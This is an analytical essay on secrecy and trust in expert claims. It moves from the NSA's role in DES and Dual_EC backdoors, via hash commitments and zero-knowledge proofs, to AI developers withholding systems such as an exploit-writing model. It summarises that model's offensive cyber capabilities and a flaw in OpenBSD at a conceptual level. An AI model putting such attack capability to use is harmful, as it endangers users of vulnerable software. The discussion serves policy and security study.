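An outsider can use Bayes' rule to combine several weak pieces of evidence. He lists the possible explanations and estimates how likely each one is. He then estimates how probable each piece of evidence would be under each explanation, multiplies those probabilities by his starting estimate for that explanation, and rescales the results to add up to 100%. The inputs below are guesses, useful mainly for showing which guesses matter.

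He considers three explanations and gives each a probability of one third:

- A: the NSA wanted DES to be as strong as possible.
- B: the NSA put a backdoor in the S-boxes.
- C: the NSA wanted sound S-boxes and a key short enough for it to search.

He knows that the NSA asked IBM to keep the design criteria secret. An agency would do this to protect either a valuable method of attack or a backdoor, so he judges the request equally likely under all three explanations. It therefore doesn't change the probability he assigns to each.

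He has also heard from Hellman that the NSA was responsible for the short key. He is taking a critic's word for this, because the Senate committee's staff largely confirmed it only in 1978. Suppose he then learns that the NSA advised the Federal Reserve, the American central bank, to use DES. An agency that knew of a backdoor would hesitate to recommend the cipher for the country's own payments, because someone else might find it.

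| | A: strong design | B: backdoor | C: searchable key |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting probability | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Chance of pressure for a shorter key | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Chance of the advice to the Federal Reserve | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| The two chances multiplied | 0.14 | 0.10 | 0.45 |
| Probability in 1977 | 20% | 14% | 65% |
| Chance that the S-boxes resist the attack published in 1990 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
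| Probability after 1990 | 23% | 2% | 75% |

The 1977 figures come from dividing 0.14, 0.10 and 0.45 by their sum, 0.69. Multiplying the two chances assumes that, under each explanation, one piece of evidence doesn't make the other more likely. If the same official had decided both matters for the same reason, the outsider would be counting one fact twice.

The next table changes one input at a time. Each cell gives the percentages for A, B and C in that order. The percentages in some cells don't add up to 100 because of rounding.

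| Change | In 1977 | After 1990 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20, 14, 65 | 23, 2, 75 |
| He starts out suspicious, with 60% on a backdoor and 20% on each of the others | 16, 34, 51 | 22, 5, 72 |
| He starts out trusting, with 80% on a strong design and 10% on each of the others | 67, 6, 27 | 71, 1, 28 |
| He dismisses Hellman's report about the key | 50, 14, 36 | 57, 2, 41 |
| He ignores the advice to the Federal Reserve | 13, 31, 56 | 17, 5, 78 |
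| He thinks silence nearly twice as likely with a backdoor (0.9 against 0.5) | 18, 23, 58 | 23, 3, 74 |
| He thinks a backdoor might well be of some other kind (0.5 for B in the last step) | 20, 14, 65 | 22, 9, 70 |

After 1990 the probability of a backdoor is below 10% in every row. The choice between A and C is much less stable, because it depends on how he interpreted the pressure for a shorter key and how much he initially trusted the NSA. The most informative fact available was about the key, although the public argument concentrated on the S-boxes.

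If he leaves out C and considers only A and B, the calculation goes badly wrong. He puts the probability of a strong design at 58% in 1977 and 93% after 1990, and concludes that the suspicious academics have lost the argument. With C included, he is even surer that the S-boxes are sound, at 98%, but he puts the probability that the NSA wanted DES to be as strong as possible at only 23%. C remains about three times as likely as A after the 1990 discovery, because both predict good S-boxes. The popular story that the NSA secretly did everyone a favour leaves out C.

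### Was the earlier distrust unreasonable?

People often take the vindication of the S-boxes as proof that the critics judged badly, and there is a serious case for this. The critics knew that the NSA also had American communications to protect, and that a backdoor in a banking standard would be dangerous if the Soviet Union discovered it. They had no positive evidence of tampering. Someone who treats every secret as sinister will reject a lot of good advice. Some critics proposed replacing the S-boxes with random ones, which would have severely weakened the cipher. Even in the illustrative calculation, the outsider puts the probability of a backdoor at only 14% in 1977, so anyone who felt sure there was one was overconfident.

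But most of the critics said only that they could not rule out a backdoor, and a one-in-seven chance of one is ample reason to say that about a national standard. The evidence that they were wrong about the S-boxes came later, so they could not have taken it into account in 1976.

The same reasoning has to apply when trust turns out badly. A government that bought cipher machines from Crypto AG in 1975 had decent reasons to believe they were secure, since they came from a specialist firm in a neutral country, but its belief was false. Hardwig accepts that a layman can have good reasons to believe an expert who turns out to have no good reasons himself. If later events could make the distrust of DES unreasonable, they would also make that government's trust unreasonable, and nobody could tell what it was reasonable to believe until the archives opened.

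So an expert's claim can be true without having been believable, if the evidence people had at the time didn't favour it. Hindsight obscures this difference, because people who know how something turned out tend to overestimate how predictable it was. The odd regularities that worried Lexar now look like signs of careful work, and it is easy to forget that outsiders couldn't read them that way then.

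People should still trust an expert more after he is proved right, to the extent that his next claim resembles the last one. Any foreign mathematician who found a hidden weakness in the S-boxes could have exploited it, so the NSA had a strong reason not to plant one. Only someone who knew the secret number could exploit the weakness in Dual_EC, so sabotage was much safer there. An outsider who trusted Dual_EC because the S-boxes had turned out well would have overlooked this difference.

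### Reviewers and sealed documents

An expert who wants people to believe him before events prove him right can let a cleared reviewer examine the secret. Goldman's fractions measure how strongly the reviewer's approval supports the claim by comparing how likely he would be to approve it if it were true and if it were false. The reviewer needs the skill to find a flaw, access to the evidence as well as a briefing about it, enough time, and the freedom to report publicly that he isn't satisfied. It also helps if someone other than the expert picks him. The Senate staff who looked into DES were independent but apparently could not check the mathematics, and the Skipjack panel had the skill but only a few weeks.

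A hash commitment needs no reviewer. The expert writes down his reasons, adds a long random number, runs both through a hash function and publishes the result, called a hash. Years later he publishes the document and the number, and anyone can recompute the hash. If the two hashes match, the document existed on the earlier date and he has not altered it since. The random number stops people from guessing a short document and checking the guess against the hash. The hash function must resist collisions, or the expert could prepare two documents with the same hash and choose between them later.

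IBM had no suitable public hash function in 1975. With one, it could have published a hash of the design criteria along with the cipher, and Coppersmith could have used it in 1994 to prove that he had not made up the criteria later. GCHQ could likewise have published hashes of its papers when they were written, and used them to answer the historians who asked in 1997 whether anyone had improved the papers since.

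The bank deciding about DES in 1978 would have gained little from such a fingerprint. It would have learned that a document existed, but not what it said or whether it was true. The expert may also never reveal the document, or he may publish the fingerprints of several contradictory documents and reveal only the one that flatters him. People would need to know in advance which fingerprint counts and when he will reveal the document behind it. A fingerprint mostly helps to settle later arguments about who knew what.

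### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof lets someone show that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Cryptographers developed the idea in the 1980s, too late for the original argument about DES. The numbers from Williamson's key exchange can illustrate how one works. A woman knows the secret exponent, $a = 4$, for which $2^a$ leaves a remainder of 5 when divided by 11. She wants to convince a doubter that she knows it without revealing it.

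1. She picks a random number $r$, say 3, and sends him the remainder of $2^r$, which is 8.
2. He tosses a coin and asks her for either $r$ or $r + a$.
3. If he asks for $r$, she sends 3, and he checks that $2^3 = 8$. If he asks for $r + a$, she sends 7, and he checks that $2^7$ leaves the same remainder as $8 \times 5$. Both leave 7.

An impostor could prepare a good answer to one of the two questions, but not to both, because the difference between the answers is $a$. She would fail half the time, so after twenty rounds with a new $r$ each time, her chance of getting through is about one in a million. The doubter learns nothing about $a$, because he gets only one of the two answers in each round, and either answer alone is a random number. With a modulus this small he could find $a$ by trial, but real systems use numbers hundreds of digits long.

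Google used a far more elaborate proof of this kind in March 2026. In *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities*, Babbush, Zalcman and colleagues (2026) estimated that a quantum computer could break the 256-bit elliptic curve that protects Bitcoin and Ethereum with 1,200 logical qubits and 90 million Toffoli gates, or with 1,450 logical qubits and 70 million gates. A logical qubit is an error-corrected unit made of hundreds of physical qubits, and Toffoli gates are the operations that largely determine how long the attack takes. Earlier published designs needed either about 200 million gates and far more qubits, or slightly fewer qubits and over 100 billion gates.

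Google's researchers had always published such designs in full, but this time they withheld the circuits (the detailed sequences of operations) because they thought criminals or hostile states might use them. Babbush and Neven (2026) also wrote in *Safeguarding cryptocurrency by disclosing quantum vulnerabilities responsibly* that unsubstantiated estimates could themselves be an attack on a currency, since its value depends on public confidence.

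The proof shows that Google has a circuit of the stated size that correctly adds points on the curve for most inputs. Point addition accounts for most of the work in the attack. Babbush and colleagues first committed to the secret circuit by publishing its fingerprint. A program then tested the circuit on about 9,000 inputs that it derived from the circuit itself, so Google could not simply pick easy ones. The proof certifies that the program ran and the circuit passed. A circuit that failed on one input in a hundred would have less than one chance in $10^{39}$ of passing 9,000 random tests.

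The paper's most alarming claims are that a machine with fewer than half a million physical qubits could run the attack, and that it could do so in minutes. The proof doesn't cover these claims, which depend on assumptions about future hardware. Babbush and colleagues state those assumptions openly, so other physicists can dispute them. This arrangement is reasonable because the only part kept secret is the part that has been proved. But a reader who hears only that Google proved its estimate will think the proof also covers the number of physical qubits and the running time.

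Software is another weak point. Trail of Bits, a security firm, reported in *We beat Google's zero-knowledge proof of quantum cryptanalysis* (2026) that it had used flaws in Google's program to forge a proof that looked better than Google's. Google then fixed the flaws. The firm concluded that such proofs still require trust, but in software and cryptography instead of scientific experts.

Outsiders soon had better evidence than the proof. Ivezic (2026), in *Google's Secret Quantum Circuits for Breaking ECC Reproduced and Improved*, reports that André Schrottenloher of the French institute Inria matched the circuits in about two months. One version of his open design, described in *Optimized Point Addition Circuits for Elliptic Curve Discrete Logarithms* (2026), uses 1,192 qubits and about 2.4 million gates per point addition, compared with 1,175 qubits and 2.7 million gates for Google's.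 By September, Long, Pender and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Record-and-Replay Arithmetic for Quantum Elliptic-Curve Point Addition*, had open circuits with lower estimated resource use than both Google's and Schrottenloher's low-gate designs, though they warned that differences in how resources are counted prevent a strict comparison.

People therefore had reason to believe Google's claim before it was vindicated, unlike the NSA's claim about DES. But proving that a solution exists also encourages others to look for it, and Google was less successful at keeping its method secret. Craig Gidney of Google recalls in *The French have the Quantum Circuits* (2026) that he found the improvement about a year earlier and wanted to publish it, but met objections. According to Ivezic, Gidney now thinks Google should have published openly, because the main technique was already visible in one of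 its earlier papers and the announcement revealed that a solution existed. GCHQ announced nothing, and outsiders took more than three years to find Cocks's scheme.

Zero-knowledge proofs work well for showing that someone has something, such as a circuit, a key or a working method. GCHQ could have used one to show that it could decrypt messages without a shared secret. But people most wanted the NSA to prove that DES had no shortcut attack and that the agency didn't know the secret number behind Dual_EC. Nobody knows how to prove that a practical cipher has no such attack, even with every document disclosed, and no proof can show that someone is ignorant of something.

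## What do these cases imply for secrecy in AI?

In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic began publishing hash commitments to software flaws that its models had found but that it would not yet describe. Outsiders can later use these commitments to check some of its claims, which nobody could do with DES. But AI developers also withhold arguments and whole systems, and OpenAI has published mathematical results without releasing the model that produced them. The history of cryptography supports trust mainly where outsiders can examine something, as they could with the S-boxes. It is of very little help in judging an unpublished argument about future AI.

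### Who has made the comparison

In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), the philosopher Nick Bostrom treats openness about code, science, safety methods, capabilities and goals as separate choices for a developer. He thinks openness about safety methods is clearly good, but is more doubtful about code and science, at least once very advanced AI is near. Bostrom does not mention cryptography, but DES was nearly the reverse of what he recommends, since NBS published the algorithm while IBM and the NSA kept their analysis of its safety secret.

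Shevlane and Dafoe's *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (2020) mentions cryptography only in passing, in a list of fields more secretive than computer security. That is true of the NSA and GCHQ but not of the open community, which has published its attacks since the 1970s. The paper's main comparison is with software vulnerabilities, flaws that let an attacker misuse a program. A researcher who finds one usually tells the software's maker first and the public later.

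Both sides in an early dispute over AI secrecy borrowed from this practice. In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that wrote plausible text, but held back the larger versions for fear that people would use them to mass-produce fake news and fake reviews. It called this an experiment in "responsible disclosure", a term from computer security. Critics used that field's usual arguments for openness, that attackers would build their own version anyway and that defenders needed something to study. Two master's students at Brown University replicated GPT-2 and published the result to show that holding it back was futile.

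Shevlane and Dafoe object that software is unusually easy to repair. Its maker can often write a patch within weeks and send it to users over the internet. People who misuse AI often exploit social habits, which are harder to change. Criminals have used a synthetic voice to impersonate a chief executive by phone, and a software patch can't change people's habit of recognising each other by voice. Locks are also hard to repair. In 2003 Matt Blaze, who had earlier defeated the Clipper chip's police access, showed how to work out a building's master key from one ordinary key. The only complete fix was to replace the master-key system, and locksmiths accused him of irresponsibility.

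Shevlane and Dafoe conclude, tentatively, that publishing AI research will harm security in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than publishing software flaws does. They were thinking mostly of fake text and voices. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic restricted in 2026, finds flaws in software, and software is where they expect disclosure to work best.

Hall et al., in *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"*, ask what AI researchers can learn from the security community's experience with transparency. They find useful parallels, but also problems that modern AI raises and other security-critical systems do not. DES suggests one such difference. A cipher's designer can publish everything except the key, but a model that can break into computers has no key to withhold, so anyone who gets a working copy also gets the ability.

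Defenders of secrecy in online debates about dangerous research have cited the early knowledge of differential cryptanalysis as a success. None of them compares AI developers with the NSA and GCHQ in any detail, so the comparisons with DES and public-key cryptography here are not theirs.

### What outsiders can examine

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is a nonprofit that studies the risks of advanced AI. Its *2018 Update* (2018) explained, under the heading "nondisclosed-by-default research", why it had decided to share less of its work. *2018 in review* (2019), also from MIRI, confirms that the policy covered its research overall. The new research aimed at what MIRI calls deconfusion, replacing muddled ideas about a subject with clear ones. Most of what MIRI withheld would therefore have been concepts and arguments.

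Outsiders cannot test a withheld argument about an AI system that nobody has built. Biham and Shamir could attack the S-boxes without IBM's permission because the tables were public. If MIRI has a sound but secret reason to expect some disaster, the public may have no evidence of the danger until the disaster happens.

MIRI resembles GCHQ more than the NSA as long as it keeps its results to itself, because it isn't asking anyone to act on them. But the 2018 post also encouraged software engineers to join the research, and they had to decide partly on trust, though they could presumably see the work after joining. A donor or government that took MIRI's advice because of its unpublished results would be much closer to the position of the bank that bought DES chips in 1978.

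Anthropic and OpenAI have withheld systems. Schneier on Security's *Mythos and Cybersecurity* (2026) reports that roughly 50 organisations, including Microsoft, Apple and Amazon Web Services, have access to Mythos Preview. Anthropic calls the arrangement Project Glasswing. According to Axios, OpenAI said in September 2026 that it would limit the full cyber capabilities of its model GPT-6 Astra to a small group of testers.

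In October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematics manuscripts by a model it had not released, as The Next Web reported. Many come with proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. A mathematician can accept such a proof without trusting OpenAI, just as anyone can check that RSA's arithmetic works without trusting its inventors. Readers can't tell from the manuscripts how the model works or how many problems it failed to solve, so the manuscripts are good evidence for the theorems but much weaker evidence of the model's reliability.

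| Case | What outsiders can examine | What they have to take on trust |
|---|---|---|
| DES in 1977 | The whole cipher | The design criteria and IBM's own attacks |
| MIRI's undisclosed research | Nothing, unless MIRI decides to publish | That the results exist and are right |
| Mythos Preview | The flaws that Anthropic has revealed, and outside tests | The flaws still secret, and the danger of a general release |
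| OpenAI's manuscripts | The proofs | How the model found them, and how often it fails |

A software flaw is also easy to check once someone has revealed it. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Computers number the data they send each other, and the numbers wrap round to zero after about four billion, like the hours on a clock. OpenBSD decides which of two numbers comes first by subtracting one from the other, which works only if they are less than about two billion apart.

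Suppose OpenBSD labels data with times on a twelve-hour clock. It is waiting for data that starts at 1 o'clock and has already received some at 2. An attacker sends it the time 7:30. OpenBSD measures the shorter way round the clock, so it treats 7:30 as both five and a half hours before 1 and five and a half hours after 2, which no legitimate time would be. It deletes the only entry in a list because the time is earlier than 1, then tries to attach a new entry to the deleted one because the time is later than 2, and crashes. A programmer can follow this reasoning without access to Mythos Preview.

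### Anthropic's sealed evidence

In April, Anthropic could explain very few of its discoveries this way, because software makers had fixed fewer than 1% of them. Carlini and colleagues therefore published SHA-3 hashes of several documents describing flaws and ways to exploit them. They promised to reveal each document within 135 days of reporting the flaw to the software's maintainers. They also admitted that a hash proves nothing about a file's contents, and that the file could even be empty.

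They say they are relying on SHA-3's pre-image resistance, which means nobody can work back from a hash to the document. That keeps the flaws secret, but preventing Anthropic from later swapping one document for another requires collision resistance. Nobody has found a collision in full SHA-3, so the mistake is only in the explanation.

By 2 November the scheme had grown to 7,349 commitments, which Anthropic (2026) lists on a public dashboard. If Anthropic withdraws a commitment, the hash stays on the list, marked as withdrawn. Outsiders can therefore count the claims that Anthropic never backs up, which makes it harder for Anthropic to reveal only the flattering ones without being noticed. The dates are less useful because they come from Anthropic's own records and can be earlier than the day it computed or listed the hash. Only a copy that someone else saved can prove that a hash existed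 on a given day.

Critics had good reasons to doubt the original announcement. Carlini and colleagues said they had found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, but human reviewers had checked only 198 reports. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos isn't a sentient super-hacker, it's a sales pitch* based its criticism on this gap. *The Boy That Cried Mythos*, a post on the security blog flyingpenguin, complained that the model's 244-page system card (the document describing its tests and risks) gave no count of newly discovered flaws or false-positive rate.

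The dashboard provides part of the answer. By November, six outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 findings and confirmed 6,009, or 94%, as real. But the firms work for Anthropic, and a finding can count as real even if someone had already reported it or the maintainers don't intend to fix it. Anthropic also prioritizes the findings that look most serious, so the 94% rate may not hold for the other 31,590 candidates. The totals include flaws that other Claude models found. The claim of thousands of real flaws now looks sound, but it is less clear how many are severe and how many Mythos Preview found.

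The software's maintainers are better witnesses, because they don't work for Anthropic and have good reason to reject reports that would waste their time. They had patched 629 of the 5,087 flaws Anthropic had reported to them. Anthropic itself calls patches a more reliable measure than its rate of true positives, but patches lag behind discoveries because they take a long time to write.

### Outside tests and the companies' interests

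The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested Mythos Preview in April 2026. According to the institute's summary, reproduced in OODA Loop's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, the model carried out multi-stage attacks on vulnerable networks when testers gave it network access and told it to attack. Such attacks would take human professionals days. Two years earlier, the best models could barely manage beginners' tasks. But Help Net Security's *Testing reveals Claude Mythos’s offensive capabilities and limits* reports that AISI also found the model could not reliably attack hardened networks by itself.

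AISI's tests are better evidence than the public had about DES in the 1970s. AISI could run the model and see what it did, whereas the Senate's staff and even the Skipjack panel relied heavily on what insiders told them. AISI also published a limit on the model's abilities, which makes it less likely that AISI was just repeating Anthropic's announcement. The tests show that Mythos Preview is a capable attacker, but they can't show whether restricting it to about 50 organisations was the right response.

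The NSA stood to gain if people believed a cipher was safe. Anthropic was telling people that its product was dangerous, which could benefit it in two ways. A model too powerful to release impresses customers and investors, and a company that holds it back looks responsible. A sincere company and a cynical one might therefore make the same announcement. Keeping a product off the general market costs money, which is some evidence of sincerity, but sharing it with the largest technology companies in the world is also good advertising. The announcement alone shouldn't persuade a sceptic much, but the patches and AISI's tests should.

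### How long a secret lasts

Outside researchers took about sixteen years to rediscover differential cryptanalysis and between three and seven to rediscover the ideas of Ellis and Cocks. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimated in May 2026 that open models, which anyone can download and run, were about four months behind closed ones. These figures do not establish that secrets in AI last about a fiftieth as long as the secret of the S-boxes did.

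The figures measure different things. Epoch compares what models can do, and the developers of an open model can match a closed one using different methods, without learning how it was built. Murphy, Biham and Shamir, by contrast, had to find the specific idea that IBM was hiding.

The two delays are also measured from different starting points. The sixteen years start when the secret's holders already had it. Outsiders can usually measure a closed model only after its developer has announced or released it, so the four months leave out any time when the developer was using it privately. The makers of open models also know what they are trying to match, and they can often pay to use the closed model and study its answers. In 1975, no outsider knew that there was a differential attack to look for. Google's secret quantum circuits are a closer parallel to closed models, because Google announced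 that they existed, and outsiders matched them in about two months.

Epoch's estimate therefore doesn't measure how long an argument can stay unpublished. It matters more for a restricted system, because it suggests how long the restriction can delay wider access to similar capabilities. If open models reached Mythos Preview's level four months after its announcement, they would have done so in early August 2026. Almost three months later, maintainers had still patched only about one in eight of the flaws Anthropic had reported.

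That comparison is rough, because Anthropic reported many of the flaws recently and skill at attacking computers may spread faster or slower than general ability. Users also have to install a patch before it protects them, so even the one-in-eight figure overstates the protection. If the four-month figure is anywhere near right for this kind of skill, attackers will get similar tools well before defenders have finished.

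### The case for withholding

Anthropic's argument for restricting Mythos Preview is mainly about misuse. Some of its engineers, who had no formal security training, asked the model one evening to find a way to take over a computer remotely, and had a complete working attack the next morning. In a test on the Firefox browser that left out some of the browser's defences, Mythos Preview turned known flaws into working exploits 181 times, while Anthropic's previous model, Opus 4.6, had done so twice in several hundred attempts. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits*, say this ability was one of the main reasons for the careful release.

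Shevlane and Dafoe's framework helps explain why a system can be more dangerous to release than a paper. They argue that publication most helps attackers in a "Goldilocks zone", who can use a method but could not have discovered it. A strong intelligence agency may already know the method, and an amateur won't understand it. A model that writes the whole attack extends this zone to amateurs. Publishing differential cryptanalysis in 1975 would have helped far fewer people, because an attacker needed access to someone else's cipher machine and the mathematical skill to use the method.

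The other half of the argument is that defenders need time. Carlini and colleagues expect AI to eventually help defenders more than attackers. They compare it with fuzzers, programs that feed random input to software until it crashes. Fuzzers did help attackers, as people first feared, but defenders now use them to protect much open-source software. The dangerous period is before defenders catch up, and Glasswing is supposed to give them a head start.

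They also appeal to cryptography. The competition for SHA-3 began in 2006 although nobody had broken SHA-2, and NIST started work on post-quantum cryptography in 2016 although useful quantum computers were probably more than a decade away. These are good precedents for acting early but poor ones for restricting access, because both efforts were public and relied on outsiders to attack the candidate algorithms.

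Richard Socher, Salesforce's chief scientist during the dispute over GPT-2, argued that researchers need access to dangerous tools to guard against them. His argument counts much more against keeping a model entirely private than against giving it to defenders first. But the maintainer of a small program who is not among the 50 still has to wait for Anthropic to report a flaw or for someone else to release a similar model.

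Another common reply is that withholding is pointless because someone else will soon publish the same thing. Shevlane and Dafoe answer that researchers should ask which decision they would want the whole field to make, since otherwise each can use the others as an excuse. This works only if other developers cooperate. Tom's Hardware, citing Axios, reported in April that OpenAI would also limit the release of a powerful cyber tool, which is some sign of cooperation.

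Bostrom worries about openness for a different reason. If every developer has the same code and ideas, the leader can't stop for six months of safety work without losing the lead to someone less careful. With enough competitors, at least one will probably go ahead without adequate safeguards. DES is not a parallel case, because the NSA was not hiding the design criteria to buy time to make ciphers safer.

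A developer with a lead may not be willing to use it for safety, though, and outsiders will find it hard to tell in advance which developers would be. Bostrom notes in a footnote that most groups will probably think themselves exceptionally altruistic and safety-oriented, whether they are or not.

### The case against withholding

Bostrom also gives one of the best arguments on the other side. Developers can fool themselves about safety more easily than about capability, because it's obvious when a model can't do a task, but a safety flaw may stay hidden for a long time. Outsiders are less attached to the project and may notice problems its developers would prefer not to see. He therefore wants developers to let outsiders work on safety and supervise their plans, even if they keep other things closed.

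Linear cryptanalysis partly supports him, because an outsider, Matsui, found the attack that IBM's designers had apparently missed. But although the cipher was public, Matsui didn't present the attack until sixteen years after NBS issued the standard. Opening a system to outsiders doesn't guarantee that they will find its faults in time.

Secrecy may also hide an organisation's decline. *Thoughts on The Weapon of Openness*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that a secretive organisation can build a reputation on early successes while hiding its later failures, and so keep public support long after its secrecy has become harmful. The essay compares secrecy to an addictive stimulant that governments should save for emergencies. The S-boxes and GCHQ's papers are old successes of the kind that could help an agency keep such a reputation.

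GCHQ is also an awkward case for this argument. It and its predecessor had worked in secret for half a century when Ellis had his idea, and the secrecy had evidently not ruined the organisation. But one discovery is weak evidence of how well an organisation works overall, and the records of failures that would settle the matter are the ones an agency is least likely to release.

Secrecy also wastes work, as when researchers at Stanford and MIT repeated what GCHQ had already done. Bostrom expects AI developers to repeat each other's work too when they stop sharing ideas. Semafor's *Tech companies go dark about AI advances* reported in February 2024 that companies that had once published their research freely were keeping more of it to themselves. It contrasts this with RISC, a simpler way of designing processors that academics at Berkeley spent years developing with government money and that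 nearly every smartphone now uses.

People who think AI is advancing too fast may not mind the duplication, since it slows everyone down. Bostrom agrees that openness would probably speed up progress and leave less time to prepare, though he thinks the effect is small. This argument doesn't work for safety research, because duplicating it slows down the work that is supposed to make the extra time useful.

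The remaining objection is about power. Elon Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI, said in 2015 that the best defence against the misuse of AI was to give it to as many people as possible. Krakovna (2016), in *Clopen AI*, writes that many people are "justifiably afraid" of leaving a few hands to build human-level AI and choose its values. Bostrom gives a simple model of how secrecy favours large organisations. Suppose that building some system takes $k$ separate ideas, and that a lone researcher has a probability $p$ of finding each one in time. He finds them all with probability $p^k$. A team of $n$ such people has a better chance of finding each idea,

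$$q = 1 - (1-p)^n$$

and its advantage over him is $(q/p)^k$.

With $p = 0.1$ and a team of ten, $q$ is about 0.65. If both sides have to find three ideas, the team is about 276 times as likely to succeed as the lone researcher. If two of the ideas are already public and only one is missing, the team is only 6.5 times as likely. Bostrom calls the model too simple to be realistic. The model also shows a risk of sharing ideas, which is that a small and possibly reckless group can more easily supply the last one.

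Spreading a capability widely is also dangerous if attack is much easier than defence. Bostrom's example is a cheap engineered microbe that would be ruinously expensive to guard against. The more people who could make one, the more likely somebody would release it.

A forum discussion, *The importance of open-source cryptography for Singleton prevention*, applies the worry about power to cryptography. A singleton is Bostrom's term for a world order with a single decision-making agency at the top. One participant asked what new cryptographic capability would be bad for the world only if its discoverer kept it secret. Another suggested a fast way to factorise large numbers. Someone who kept such a method secret could break RSA while everyone else went on using it, and could probably do more damage than by publishing the method.

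Publishing the factoring method would help because people could move to ciphers that don't depend on factorising, although messages that eavesdroppers had already recorded would still be exposed. People can't abandon all the software in which Mythos Preview finds flaws, so a period of secrecy is easier to justify for Anthropic than for the person with the factoring method, provided that the software's maintainers get the details and have time to fix the flaws.
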